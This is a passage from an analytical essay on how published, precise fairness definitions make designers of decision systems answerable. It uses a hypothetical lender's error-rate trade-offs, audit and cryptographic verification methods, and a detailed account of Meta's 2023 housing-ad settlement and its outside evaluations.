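For Policy 1, the first total is 5 × 132 + 170 = 830. Policy 1 is the cheapest at these costs, so a lender with a tolerance of 10 points would choose it. With a tolerance of 5 points, Policy 1's gap is too large, so the lender would choose Policy 2. Both policies refuse 132 good borrowers, but Policy 2 moves 12 of those refusals from Group B to Group A and leads to 30 more bad loans. A lender that sets the tolerance at 5 instead of 10 is therefore deciding that a narrower gap is worth 30 more bad loans.

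If α is doubled to 10, approving everyone gives the lowest total loss, and it satisfies any tolerance because it leaves no gap. The switch happens when a wrongful refusal is counted as a little more than six times as bad as a wrongful approval. Two advisers who put the ratio at 5 and 10 might both sound reasonable, but the first would have the lender refuse almost half its applicants and the second would have it refuse nobody.

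The cost ratio also implies a cut-off. If an applicant has a probability q of repaying, the expected cost is qα for refusing and (1 − q)β for approving. Approving has the lower expected cost when q is greater than β/(α + β). With α = 5 and β = 1, the lender should approve anyone with more than a 17 percent chance of repaying, and with α = 10, anyone with more than a 9 percent chance. Under Policy 1, about 14 percent of the people refused would have repaid, so refusing them makes sense at the first ratio but not the second.

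A lender that counts a wrongful refusal as five times worse than a wrongful approval would approve anyone with at least about a 17 percent chance of repaying. Few commercial lenders would accept that cut-off. The lender in Hardt, Price and Srebro's credit-score example breaks even when 18 percent of its borrowers default, so it requires an 82 percent chance of repayment. A wrongful approval loses it about 4.6 times as much profit as a wrongful refusal. If a lender announced the five-to-one weighting but refused people with a 70 percent chance of repaying, an auditor could point out that its decisions contradicted its stated values. This check works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate.

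The unit of counting can matter too. Policy 1 and Policy 2 each refuse 132 good borrowers. But the original formula, which averages the groups' false negative rates weighted by population, gives 14 percent for Policy 1 and 13.5 percent for Policy 2, which makes Policy 2 look better at avoiding wrongful refusals. The averages differ because Group B has fewer good borrowers, so each refusal there raises the group's rate by more.

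Wu and colleagues themselves object to the tolerance because a designer usually knows in advance which group will do worse. If a lender knows that it wrongly refuses Black applicants more often, a tolerance of five points lets it continue to do so, up to that limit. If it instead uses the tolerance to favour Black applicants, it risks a legal challenge. A definition could reduce the first problem by requiring the average gap over several years to be close to zero.

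Chance also affects the measured gap. Even if the lender knew exactly who would repay, the 3-point gap under Policy 2 would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points at the 95 percent confidence level. The underlying gap could be as large as 7 points, which is outside the tolerance. A definition should therefore state whether the tolerance applies to the measured gap alone or to the whole margin of error. Under the stricter rule, this lender would need a measured gap of less than one point, so only a much larger lender could pass reliably.

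No calculation can show that α should be 5 or that τ should be 5 points. These are judgements about how much one person's loss matters compared with another's. A company may make them itself or agree numerical targets with a government, as Meta did for its housing advertisements. Jacobs and Wallach argue that when designers present such choices as mathematics, they hide the choices from the people most likely to be affected. A definition should give a reason for each number, so that people who can't follow the formula can still dispute the reason.

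### Adjustments, reasons and revision

The lender could narrow its gap without Policy 2 by starting from Policy 1 and refusing another 18 good borrowers in Group A. This would raise Group A's false negative rate from 10 to 13 percent and leave Group B's at 18 percent, so the gap would be 5 points, just within the tolerance. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

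Weerts and colleagues explain how an ordinary fairness method can have this effect. Hardt, Price and Srebro's procedure for reaching equalized odds can use different cut-offs for each group and, where those are not enough, choose between two cut-offs at random. Neither technique makes the model better at predicting which borrowers will repay. If the model predicts less accurately for one group at every cut-off, the procedure can equalise the error rates only by making its decisions about the other group less accurate.

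Including both error costs discourages levelling down but does not prevent it. With α = 5, refusing the extra 18 people would bring the total cost to 920, which is higher than Policy 2's 860 but lower than the 1,000 for approving everyone. Without Policy 2, levelling down would be the preferred option under the formula. The lender could add a rule that no group's false negative rate may rise, but that would also rule out Policy 2, which raises Group A's rate from 10 to 12 percent. A more workable rule would allow a rise in one group only if the other group's rate falls.

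Designers can also adjust the data. Wu and colleagues describe a technique called massaging, in which a designer changes some of the recorded outcomes for a disadvantaged group from negative to positive before training a model. This may be reasonable if the records are biased. But if the designer then tests the model on the altered records, the result depends partly on the designer's own changes. A definition that allows massaging should require the designer to report results for the original records as well.

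The reason for an adjustment helps determine its size. In another example from Weerts and colleagues, an employer trains a hiring model on appraisal scores, and prejudice has lowered the scores of everyone in one group by about the same amount. The employer can correct for this by lowering that group's cut-off by the same amount. If prejudice had affected some members of the group much more than others, a single lower cut-off would help some people too much and others too little. The designer therefore has to say how past discrimination changed the data, not just that it occurred.

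A specific reason can also show when an adjustment should end. The hypothetical lender adjusts its model because it has few records of Group B. Once the lender has opened branches, collected several years of repayment data and found that the model predicts equally well for both groups, that reason no longer applies. If a gap between the groups remains, the lender needs another explanation for it, which may call for another measure.

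The Atlantic Council warns that organisations need to keep revisiting what a principle requires, because new problems keep arising. But a designer that can revise its definition at any time can hide a failure. Suppose the lender finds Policy 2 expensive, raises its tolerance from 5 points to 10 and returns to Policy 1. It could truthfully report that it had met its definition of fairness every year. To prevent this, the definition could require the lender to announce any change before it takes effect, give a reason and report its results under both versions for at least a year. Outsiders would then see that the gap had grown from 3 points to 8 and that the lender had failed its old test.

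## How does publishing a definition make designers answerable?

Suppose the invented lender publishes its definition in January, uses Policy 2 for a year, and reports that its false negative rates differed by 3 points. Outsiders can now do things they could not do when the lender promised only to be fair. Albiston and colleagues describe accountability as a sequence of preventing violations, detecting them, gathering evidence, judging, and punishing.

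| Stage | The lender promises only "fairness" | The lender publishes its definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Is your system fair?" | "What were the two false negative rates, and how many of the people you approved at random repaid?" |
| Check | The lender can offer whichever measure looks best | An auditor can recalculate the rates from the lender's records |
| Judge | The lender and its critics each apply their own measure | A gap above 5 points is a failure on the lender's own terms |
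| Sanction | Nobody can easily prove that the lender broke its word | A regulator could treat a false report as a false statement to customers |

The definition may also prevent some violations. An employee who wants to bring back Policy 1 can see that its 8-point gap would exceed the limit, and a colleague can object by citing the limit.

Checking the rates takes a lot of data, because the lender learns about the people it would refuse only by approving a random tenth of them. Suppose it would refuse 550 people in Group B, of whom 60 would repay. It lends to 55 of them, and on average 6 of those repay. Multiplying by ten gives the correct figure of 60 and a false negative rate of 15 percent. But chance could easily produce 2 repayments or 10, which would change the estimated rate to 6 or 23 percent, so an auditor could not tell whether a lender of this size had kept within 5 points. Because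 the definition specifies the random tenth, the auditor can at least show why the test is too weak and ask for a larger sample or several years of results.

Agreeing on a definition in advance can also separate the question of whether a tool meets the definition from the question of whether the definition is a good one. People often argue about both at once. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes the quarrel over COMPAS partly to a lack of clarity about how people were assessing fairness. If Broward County had chosen a measure before it began using the tool, ProPublica could have asked the two questions separately.

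### Why the date matters

A lender that tests its system before defining unfairness can write the definition to fit the results. If it finds that Policy 1 has a gap of 8 points, it can publish a tolerance of 10 and announce that it has passed. Another lender might publish the same tolerance before testing and then find the same gap. The two definitions would be identical, but only the second lender risked failing.

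Scientists deal with a similar problem through preregistration, in which they submit their hypotheses and methods to a journal or neutral party before collecting data. Meding and Hagendorff suggest using it to protect against fairness hacking. Designers could register the measure, the groups, the limit and their reasons for choosing them, and could still run other analyses later if they labelled those as exploratory.

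Registration proves that a plan existed on a certain date. The designer may still have tested the system in private beforehand, so the safest test uses data that do not yet exist, such as next year's applications. Registration also doesn't show that the measure suits the problem. Meding and Hagendorff say that protections against choosing a measure for its favorable results are still at an early stage. Statisticians can correct for testing many groups, but they have no formula that corrects for picking a convenient definition of fairness.

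Someone other than the designer should keep the dated record. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that a government agency has a conflict of interest if it keeps the record that others use to check its system. The paper suggests a regulator, a standards body or a group of interested parties instead. The public registers in which governments list their algorithms could hold the record. Outsiders can test little from an entry that describes only a system's purpose. If the entry also included the measure, the groups, the limit and every earlier version of the definition, they could see when the definition changed and whether that was before or after a bad result.

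### Testing 20 groups

Suppose the lender registers 20 groups and treats them all alike. An auditor tests each group for a gap at the 5 percent significance level, so each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the auditor has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" gap in a system that has none.

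The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each of the 20 tests to:

0.05 / 20 = 0.0025

Each group now has a 0.25 percent chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one falls to 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or 4.9 percent. Even if the tests are not independent, the chance cannot exceed 20 × 0.0025, or 5 percent.

The correction also makes the auditor miss more real gaps. If each measured gap has a typical random error (standard deviation) of 2 points, a gap must reach about 3.9 points to count as significant without the correction and about 6 points with it. The auditor's chance of detecting a real gap of 5 points drops from 71 to 30 percent. If a designer pads the list with irrelevant groups to hide a gap, registration lets critics object before the test.

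The correction is meant for someone who searches many groups for a gap. If the lender instead has to show that all 20 gaps are within its tolerance, it needs no correction, because a single failed test defeats its claim. A forum that puts the burden of proof on the lender in this way also removes the advantage of adding unnecessary groups to the list.

### Sealed envelopes

A lender may not want to publish its model, because competitors could copy it and applicants could game it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that it doesn't have to. They also doubt that publishing the software would be enough. When a system learns from data, its source code reveals the learning method but not the resulting rule. An applicant also cannot tell whether the lender used the published rule in her case. They aim for "procedural regularity", meaning that a decision-maker applies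 the same announced rules in every case.

Their basic tool is the cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It works like this:

1. The lender runs its model file through a mathematical procedure that produces a short string of characters, called the commitment, and an opening key.
2. It publishes the commitment somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper. Nobody can work out the model from it.
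3. If a court later demands the model, the lender hands over the file and the key, and the court checks them against the commitment.
4. If the lender has changed the file, the check fails. Finding a different file and key that would pass is practically impossible.

Even after making a commitment, the lender can seal a meaningless file or refuse to open the envelope. The court would know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could punish the lender and assume that the missing file would have counted against it.

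Zero-knowledge proofs can prevent much of this. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. The lender makes separate commitments to its model, an applicant's data and its decision. It then proves that the committed model, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. The applicant learns nothing about the model's contents, but she and other applicants can compare commitments to confirm that the lender used the same model for all of them. The lender could also prove that her result would have been the same if her file had listed a different gender.

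The lender has to commit to the model before it makes any decisions. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a corrupt tax authority that picks the people it wants to audit, guesses what their tax returns will contain, and writes a rule that selects them. The authority could then apply that rule with perfect consistency.

Kroll and colleagues discuss the lottery by which the US State Department awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The department initially announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspect that the lottery favours certain people, which can expose winners to reprisals as supposed American collaborators. Publishing the program would not let anyone check the result by repeating the draw, because the program draws new random numbers each time it runs. Publishing the list of entrants would violate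 their privacy. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department commit to the program and the applications, and then help to generate a random starting number in public, from which the program would calculate all its random choices. A zero-knowledge proof would show that these inputs lead to the announced result.

Even then, the department could add fake entrants and give any places they win to its friends, and ruling this out is technically difficult. Similarly, the lender could prove that it applied one model to every application in its files, but not that the files include everyone who tried to apply.

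Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes and not in the code. Kroll and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that a consistently applied rule may still be bad policy and that technical tools for non-discrimination generally require a well-defined notion of fairness. This requirement favours tailored definitions, because a lender may be able to prove mathematically that its model meets a stated limit on a stated measure, but nobody can prove that a model is "fair".

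### Proving that a secret model meets a limit

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) bases such a proof on an upper limit on the gap between two groups, calculated from the model's internal weights and some summary facts about the groups. Suppose a model scores applicants by adding up weighted facts about them, and the groups differ only in average income. The difference between the groups' average scores is then the weight on income multiplied by the difference in average income, so nobody needs to examine individual applicants. The more obvious method is to prove each of the model's predictions on a public dataset and then compare the groups, but this is slow for large models, and the result holds only for that dataset.

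Zhang and colleagues derived limits of this kind for neural networks. Their system generated a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which they estimate is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. But the limit applies to the difference in average scores, so a lender that uses a cut-off to turn scores into decisions could still have a larger gap in approvals. The proof also depends on the summary facts. If the lender takes these from a national census and its applicants differ from the national population, the proof may not hold for those applicants.

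Large language models are still too big for this approach. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that took up to 15 minutes to prove a single output of a model with 13 billion parameters. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* concludes that such proofs still fall well short of what evaluating grant applications would require.

An auditor can also save effort by making the lender do most of the testing. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a simple version in which the auditor draws the cases, the model's owner reports a result for each, and the auditor rechecks a few at random. If the auditor draws 2,000 cases, a lender that wants its error rate to look five points lower than it is must falsify at least 100 results. Each recheck has at least a 5 percent chance of finding one, so 60 rechecks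 would miss all of them only about 5 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The number of rechecks needed to verify a rate to within a margin g grows in proportion to 1/g, and the number of results the owner must report grows in proportion to 1/g².

The method assumes that the auditor collects the cases after the lender has finalized its model, because otherwise the lender could tune the model to them. The two sides must also largely agree on how to label a case. Couteau and colleagues' protocols for handling disagreement work only if the margin is more than twice the average disagreement. If the lender and the auditor disagreed about whether a loan counted as "repaid" in 3 percent of cases, these protocols could not verify a rate to within 5 points. "Never more than 90 days late" leaves much less room for such disagreement than "repaid".

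A lender could also pass an audit and then change its model, a problem that *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers inherent in one-time audits. Commitments help by letting applicants see that later decisions came from a different model. But people can also trust a technical proof too much. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that fallacies in existing verification processes create loopholes for dishonest developers and lead to misplaced trust. For instance, a lender could truthfully advertise a "mathematically proven" limit on average scores to customers who care about approvals.

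### Do people understand the measures?

Wu and colleagues want designers to state a definition in language that everyday users understand. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can follow such statements. In their first online survey, 147 American adults read a plain-language version of demographic parity and answered nine questions about it. One asked whether the rule always lets a hiring manager send offers only to the most qualified applicants, which it does not. The average score was 6.2 out of 9, but seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing could have earned a good part of that score.

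In the second survey, Saha and colleagues randomly assigned 349 people to one of four hiring rules, which equalised selection rates, false negative rates, false positive rates or both error rates. They added pictures to the explanations and dropped questions that did not fit well with the rest. On average, people answered 53 percent of the remaining questions correctly. Those with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school.

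The false negative rule was the hardest to understand, with scores 11 points lower than for demographic parity. That comparison is shaky, because Saha and colleagues kept only four questions about the false negative rule. But several participants also said they did not understand why qualified candidates were being rejected at all. This is awkward for the invented lender, which chose this measure. The lender could try saying instead that, among people who would repay, nearly the same share of each group must get a loan. This is mathematically equivalent and avoids drawing attention to the refusals, but the study did not test whether such a change helps.

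In the second survey, people who were confident they understood a rule scored no better than people who were not. A lender should therefore test what its customers understand instead of asking them whether its definition is clear. Approval is also poor evidence of understanding. In the first survey, people who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 out of 9, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The same tendency was present but very weak in the second survey.

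Publishing a definition can still be useful despite these results, because a journalist or an advocacy group can read it on other people's behalf. But the results suggest that some of the people with the most reason to object will need this help. Saha and colleagues note that biased systems may do the most harm to marginalised people and those with less education, and in their surveys the less educated participants found the rules harder to understand.

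### Liability without transparency

Some lawyers think designers can be answerable without publishing anything. Nachbar (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, points out that nobody can observe a human manager's thoughts either, yet American discrimination law has long held managers to account. In a typical employment case, a worker presents evidence that suggests discrimination, the employer must offer a legitimate reason for its decision, and the worker can then try to show that the reason is a pretext. The risk of losing such a case encourages employers to keep records and be able to explain their decisions.

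Nachbar argues that the same process can work for software. Even a perfectly transparent program shows only what it does, not why its designers wanted it to do that, and the reason matters legally. He thinks the only necessary change is to stop employers from defending themselves by saying that a machine made the decision. If damages match the harm, liability can "buy the accountability we desire, with or without transparency".

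Nachbar's approach is attractive where outsiders can see the outcomes. A union that notices an employer has stopped promoting women can bring a complaint without examining the employer's software. The approach also spares companies the expense of explaining systems that nobody has reason to suspect. But a borrower who is refused a loan sees only her own refusal, and she cannot show a disparity without data on other applicants. The approach also depends on the law treating a disparity as a reason to demand an explanation. Federal agencies in the United States have stopped treating disparities this way in many cases, which leaves more to private lawsuits and the states. Nachbar acknowledges that much hidden discrimination can occur before anyone can detect a pretext.

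Liability and publication can reinforce each other. An employer that comes up with its reason after a lawsuit begins invites suspicion that the reason is a pretext. If the employer registered the reason before using the system, a court has better grounds for believing it, and a worker can point out any decision that doesn't fit it.

### Data, checkers and penalties

If the lender publishes its definition without giving access to its data, outsiders can only compare one of the lender's numbers with another. They can see that 3 is less than 5, but not whether the lender left out some applicants or counted late payers as good borrowers. The lender could give access without publishing personal data by showing its records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

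The auditor has to be independent and have enough time and skill. A lender that chooses its own auditor can look for one that is easy to satisfy. Albiston and colleagues report a large gap between the rules on paper and the authorities' ability to detect violations at scale in complex digital systems. Paris and colleagues note that companies often cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify limiting outsiders' access. Zero-knowledge proofs weaken that excuse for the claims they can cover, but someone still has to check the quality of the data.

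The people affected must be able to use the evidence too. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a system that reportedly allowed doctors at the American health insurer Cigna to reject many claims at once, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The rejection letters were vague, and patients had to appeal to dispute the decision. Patients could not have learned from a published error rate why Cigna had refused their claims, and publishing it would not have given anyone the authority to reverse the refusals.

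Finally, breaking the definition has to cost more than following it. Policy 2 leads to 30 more bad loans a year than Policy 1. If a bad loan costs the lender $2,000, it can save $60,000 by quietly going back to Policy 1. If an auditor has a one-in-four chance of noticing, the fine and the lost business together would have to exceed $240,000 to make the switch unprofitable. With no penalty, the lender could report a gap of 8 points every December, admit that its limit was 5, and keep using Policy 1.

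## What happened when Meta had to meet a precise public target?

In January 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accepted a numerical limit on unfairness in how it shows housing advertisements. An outside reviewer would check its figures, and a court would enforce the terms. Advertisers choose which users are eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's software selects which of them see it, partly by predicting who will respond. The software can therefore show an advertisement for a flat mainly to white users, or mainly to women, even if the advertiser did not ask for this.

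The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in American housing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* says the complaint objected to Meta's targeting options, to a tool that found users similar to an audience the advertiser supplied, and to the software that delivered the ads. Meta settled the same day. It agreed to stop using the tool for housing advertisements, pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed, and build a system to reduce disparities by race and sex. Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022) reported that Meta denied liability and wrongdoing.

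The penalty was tiny for a company of Meta's size. The department's main leverage was its power to end the settlement and take Meta to trial if it found the new system inadequate. The two sides still had to agree on how much the system must achieve, and they announced the numbers in a joint letter to the judge (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023). Their agreement extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

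### How the settlement measured unfairness

Meta counts an impression each time it shows an advertisement to a user. For each advertisement and each group g, the settlement compares two shares of impressions:

- Eligible ratio, E(g): of all the impressions that eligible users received from any advertiser in the past 30 days, the share that went to users in group g
- Delivery ratio, D(g): of this advertisement's impressions, the share that went to users in group g

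The variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

Variance = ½ × Σ |E(g) − D(g)|

Variance here means the smallest share of the advertisement's impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to make the two sets of ratios match. The word has a different meaning in ordinary statistics.

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat. Over the past month, women received 60 percent of all impressions that went to eligible users. Meta shows the flat 2,000 times, 960 of them to women, so their delivery ratio is 48 percent. The variance is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.48| + |0.40 − 0.52|), or 12 percent. Meta would have to move 240 impressions from men to women to reduce the variance to zero, or 40 to reduce it to 10 percent.

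The measure resembles demographic parity, because it compares who sees the advertisement for the flat, regardless of who would have rented it. That suits advertising, since nobody can record how people would have responded to an advertisement they never saw. But the baseline depends on how many advertisements each group already sees. If women are half of the eligible users but spend more time on Facebook, the target audience for the flat might be 60 percent women.

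An advertisement can also meet a limit of 10 percent despite a severe disparity for a small group. The settlement uses four racial categories: white, African American, Hispanic and other. Suppose African Americans account for 10 percent of the eligible impressions. If Meta shows them none of an advertisement and gives their share to white users, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or exactly 10 percent, which is within the limit.

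A stricter limit of 5 percent, which fewer advertisements had to meet, gave some protection against this. The settlement set a minimum coverage for each limit, which was the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within it. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance to 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions by sex, and for 81.0 percent by estimated race. For the 5 percent limit, the required coverage was 84.5 percent by sex and 61.0 percent by estimated race. Slightly lower targets applied to all advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

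### How Meta adjusted its auctions

Meta calls its solution the Variance Reduction System. It works through the auction that Meta holds whenever it has a space to fill on a user's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

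The estimated action rate is the chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf.

While an advertisement runs, the system periodically measures its variance and multiplies the bid by a factor that makes the advertisement more or less likely to win. Suppose Meta bids $2 to show the advertisement for the flat to a particular woman, with an estimated action rate of 2 percent and a quality score of 0.010. The total value is 2 × 0.02 + 0.010, or 0.050, so it loses to a rival advertisement worth 0.055. If the advertisement has been shown to women too rarely, the system might multiply the bid by 1.25. This raises the total value to 0.060, and the advertisement wins.

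The part of the system that decides whether to raise or lower the bid receives a string of numbers summarising the woman as a viewer, along with the latest variance, but not her sex or race. It predicts which change is more likely to reduce the disparity. To measure the disparity, Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surnames and ZIP codes. It then adds random noise to the racial totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

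Advertisers learn neither the multiplier nor its effect on what they pay.

### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved the choice. Meta sent Guidehouse figures every four months. The results below come from four Guidehouse reports, beginning with *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and ending with *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Each cell gives the share of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions that stayed within the limit, followed by the target for that period.

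| Period | Sex, 10% limit | Sex, 5% limit | Race, 10% limit | Race, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 89.7% (82.6%) | 81.6% (73.2%) | 77.2% (72.2%) | 56.7% (54.3%) |
| May–August 2023 | 94.5% (87.2%) | 89.1% (79.1%) | 81.0% (76.1%) | 61.6% (57.5%) |
| January–April 2024 | 95.5% (91.7%) | 87.5% (84.5%) | 82.9% (81.0%) | 64.3% (61.0%) |
| May–August 2024 | 95.1% (91.7%) | 89.0% (84.5%) | 85.5% (81.0%) | 68.8% (61.0%) |

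Meta met every target, and Guidehouse also verified its compliance for the last four months of 2023. In each of the four periods in the table, Guidehouse's own calculation of coverage matched Meta's exactly. However, Guidehouse started from totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement, so it could confirm that Meta had done the sums correctly but not that the totals were right.

Guidehouse therefore also created artificial users and advertisements and ran them through Meta's process. In one test, it had Meta process the same data 30 times to see how much the privacy noise affected the results. The measured variance of one advertisement ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent, although its impressions never changed. On average, the noise made Meta's results worse, raising the variance from 5.0 to 6.7 percent and cutting the share of advertisements within the 5 percent limit from 54.2 to 32.9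 percent. Guidehouse later described conditions in which noise could help Meta instead, for example if many advertisements lay just above a limit and the noise pushed some below it. In the figures for summer 2024, more advertisements lay just below the limits than just above them.

The reviews also found faults. Follow-up work on one of Guidehouse's artificial tests led Meta to discover that it had been measuring some eligible audiences from samples that were too small, and it replaced the faulty software in January 2024. In its review of early 2024, Guidehouse found that Meta's calculation had left out some housing advertisements that advertisers had also labelled as credit or employment. Guidehouse added them, recalculated the coverage and found that Meta still passed. It could do this because the settlement stated which advertisements counted. If Meta had promised only "equitable" delivery,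 Guidehouse would have had no list to compare with Meta's.

But the targets also limited what Guidehouse had reason to ask for. Under the settlement, Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance with the targets, and the court could resolve disputes about what that included. The targets did not cover the price of an advertisement or the number of people who saw it. Imana and colleagues report that Guidehouse received no information on costs and ran no test advertisements of its own.

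### Testing the system from outside

Guidehouse's coverage figures cannot show how much difference the system made, because they cover only advertisements that went through it. Imana and colleagues wanted to compare the same advertisement with and without the system. They could not use real housing advertisements, because advertisers must declare these as housing, which switches the system on. Instead they bought advertisements for other things and declared one copy of each as housing.

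They used six advertisements, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two copies went to separate audiences so that the copies would not bid against each other. They tested each advertisement for race and for sex, using three pairs of audiences each time, for a total of 36 paired experiments.

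| | Race (18 pairs) | Sex (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the system | Variance above 10% in all 18 | Variance below 5% in 15 |
| With the system | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 | Lower still in some pairs |

Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so for the racial result they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the advertisements that had gone through the system. This method builds in some of the agreement between the two ratios, because results that cluster together always lie close to their own average. However, the clustering is good evidence that the system worked. The researchers had chosen the hair product for its stereotypical association with Black women and golf for its association with white men, yet with the system on, Black users' share of impressions was within 10 percentage points of 42 percent for every advertisement in the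 race tests.

On average across all 36 pairs, the system also reduced the number of different people who saw the advertisement by 9.82 percent and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02 percent. The budgets were fixed, so paying more for some impressions left less money for others. Meta had passed the cost of its settlement on to advertisers, and some users missed advertisements they would otherwise have seen.

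Imana and colleagues showed that this loss of reach was avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, they split the $20 into four separate $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, more people in every group saw the advertisement than with Meta's system. They don't offer this as a finished solution, because equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions and many advertisers don't know the race of their audience. But Meta already estimates race for its own system and could split the budgets itself.

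### What the settlement allowed

Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see a home, partly because the targets are measured in impressions, not people. Imana and colleagues imagine an advertisement that Meta shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women have equal eligible ratios, the variance is zero, but 100 times as many men as women have seen the advertisement.

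Meta was also free to choose which advertisements stayed within the limits. It could let 19 percent of its advertisements exceed the 10 percent limit for race, and these could be the largest, because an advertisement with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, because Meta publishes figures on those. The largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of all impressions.

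This calculation assumes that housing advertisements vary in size as political ones do, and it shows only what Meta could have done. Guidehouse's results are a weak check on whether Meta did favour small advertisements. In summer 2024, 85.5 percent of advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions were within the 10 percent limit for race, compared with 83.8 percent of all those with at least 300, so those with 300 to 1,000 did worse than the larger ones. But the results group advertisements that have 2,000 impressions with those that have 2 million, so they can't show how Meta treated the largest. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate coverage targets for advertisements of different sizes and having the reviewer analyse how large the failing advertisements are.

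Meta could also meet the targets by levelling down, just as the invented lender could narrow its gap by refusing more good borrowers in Group A. Variance depends only on each group's share of the impressions, not on the total. Suppose men and women have equal eligible ratios, and Meta shows a housing ad 1,300 times to men and 700 times to women. The variance is 15 percent. If Meta cuts the men's impressions to 700, the variance falls to zero, even though women see the ad no more often than before.

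Imana and colleagues found levelling down in practice. They tested the hair-product advertisement three times for race and three times for sex. In four of the six tests, turning the system on reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers and the other did not gain a corresponding number. These counts come from a corrected version of the paper, because the original contained miscalculated figures for men.

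The tests show that an advertisement can comply with the limit while both groups see less of it. A rule that the total number of people reached must not fall would have prevented this. Six tests of one advertisement can't show how common the problem is for housing, or which advertisements people saw instead. When an advertisement loses an auction, Meta fills the space with another, which might also be for a home.

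The settlement also left out some people and advertisements. The complaint had alleged discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets cover only race and sex, and each is measured separately. An advertisement could therefore meet both targets even if it was rarely shown to Black women. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the advocacy group Upturn that draws on the work of Imana and colleagues, argues that a better system would cover every protected characteristic and all advertisements for economic opportunities, including education and health care. It would also define its goals without reference to past delivery. Under the settlement, the eligible ratio depends on who saw advertisements in the previous month, which Meta's software helped to determine.

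Meta's education advertising is still in dispute. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that Meta steers advertisements for colleges by race. A court in Washington, D.C., refused to dismiss the suit in July 2025.

### The same system without a published target

The settlement required the new system only for housing advertisements. Meta chose to extend it, and in October Austin (2023), a Meta vice president, announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that it was also running on American employment and credit advertisements. Austin called this "another important step" towards fairness and equity. Meta did not publish a limit or a coverage target for these advertisements.

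Imana and colleagues tested the extension by declaring copies of the hair-product advertisement as employment ads and as credit ads, again on three audiences. The variances below use their estimate that Black users' eligible ratio was 42 percent.

| How they declared the advertisement | Impressions that went to Black users | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
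| No special category | 60–65% | 18–23% |

For employment and credit advertisements, the result was closer to having no system than to the result for housing. Meta's announcement was still true, because it had launched the system for those advertisements. But without a number, readers could not tell that the system might have a much weaker effect on them than on housing advertisements.

This comparison is the closest thing in the case to an experiment on published targets, because the company, the advertisement and nominally the system were the same. But it was small, using a single advertisement on three audiences, and the advertisement was for a hair product rather than a job or a loan. Imana and colleagues infer that Meta applied looser standards where no law required strict ones, which fits the results. Alternatively, Meta may not yet have tuned the system well for its newer uses. Besides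 published targets, housing also had a reviewer, a judge and a federal department ready to sue. The comparison suggests that the targets and this oversight together made a difference, but it cannot separate the effect of publishing a precise target from the effect of enforcing it.

### After the oversight was due to end

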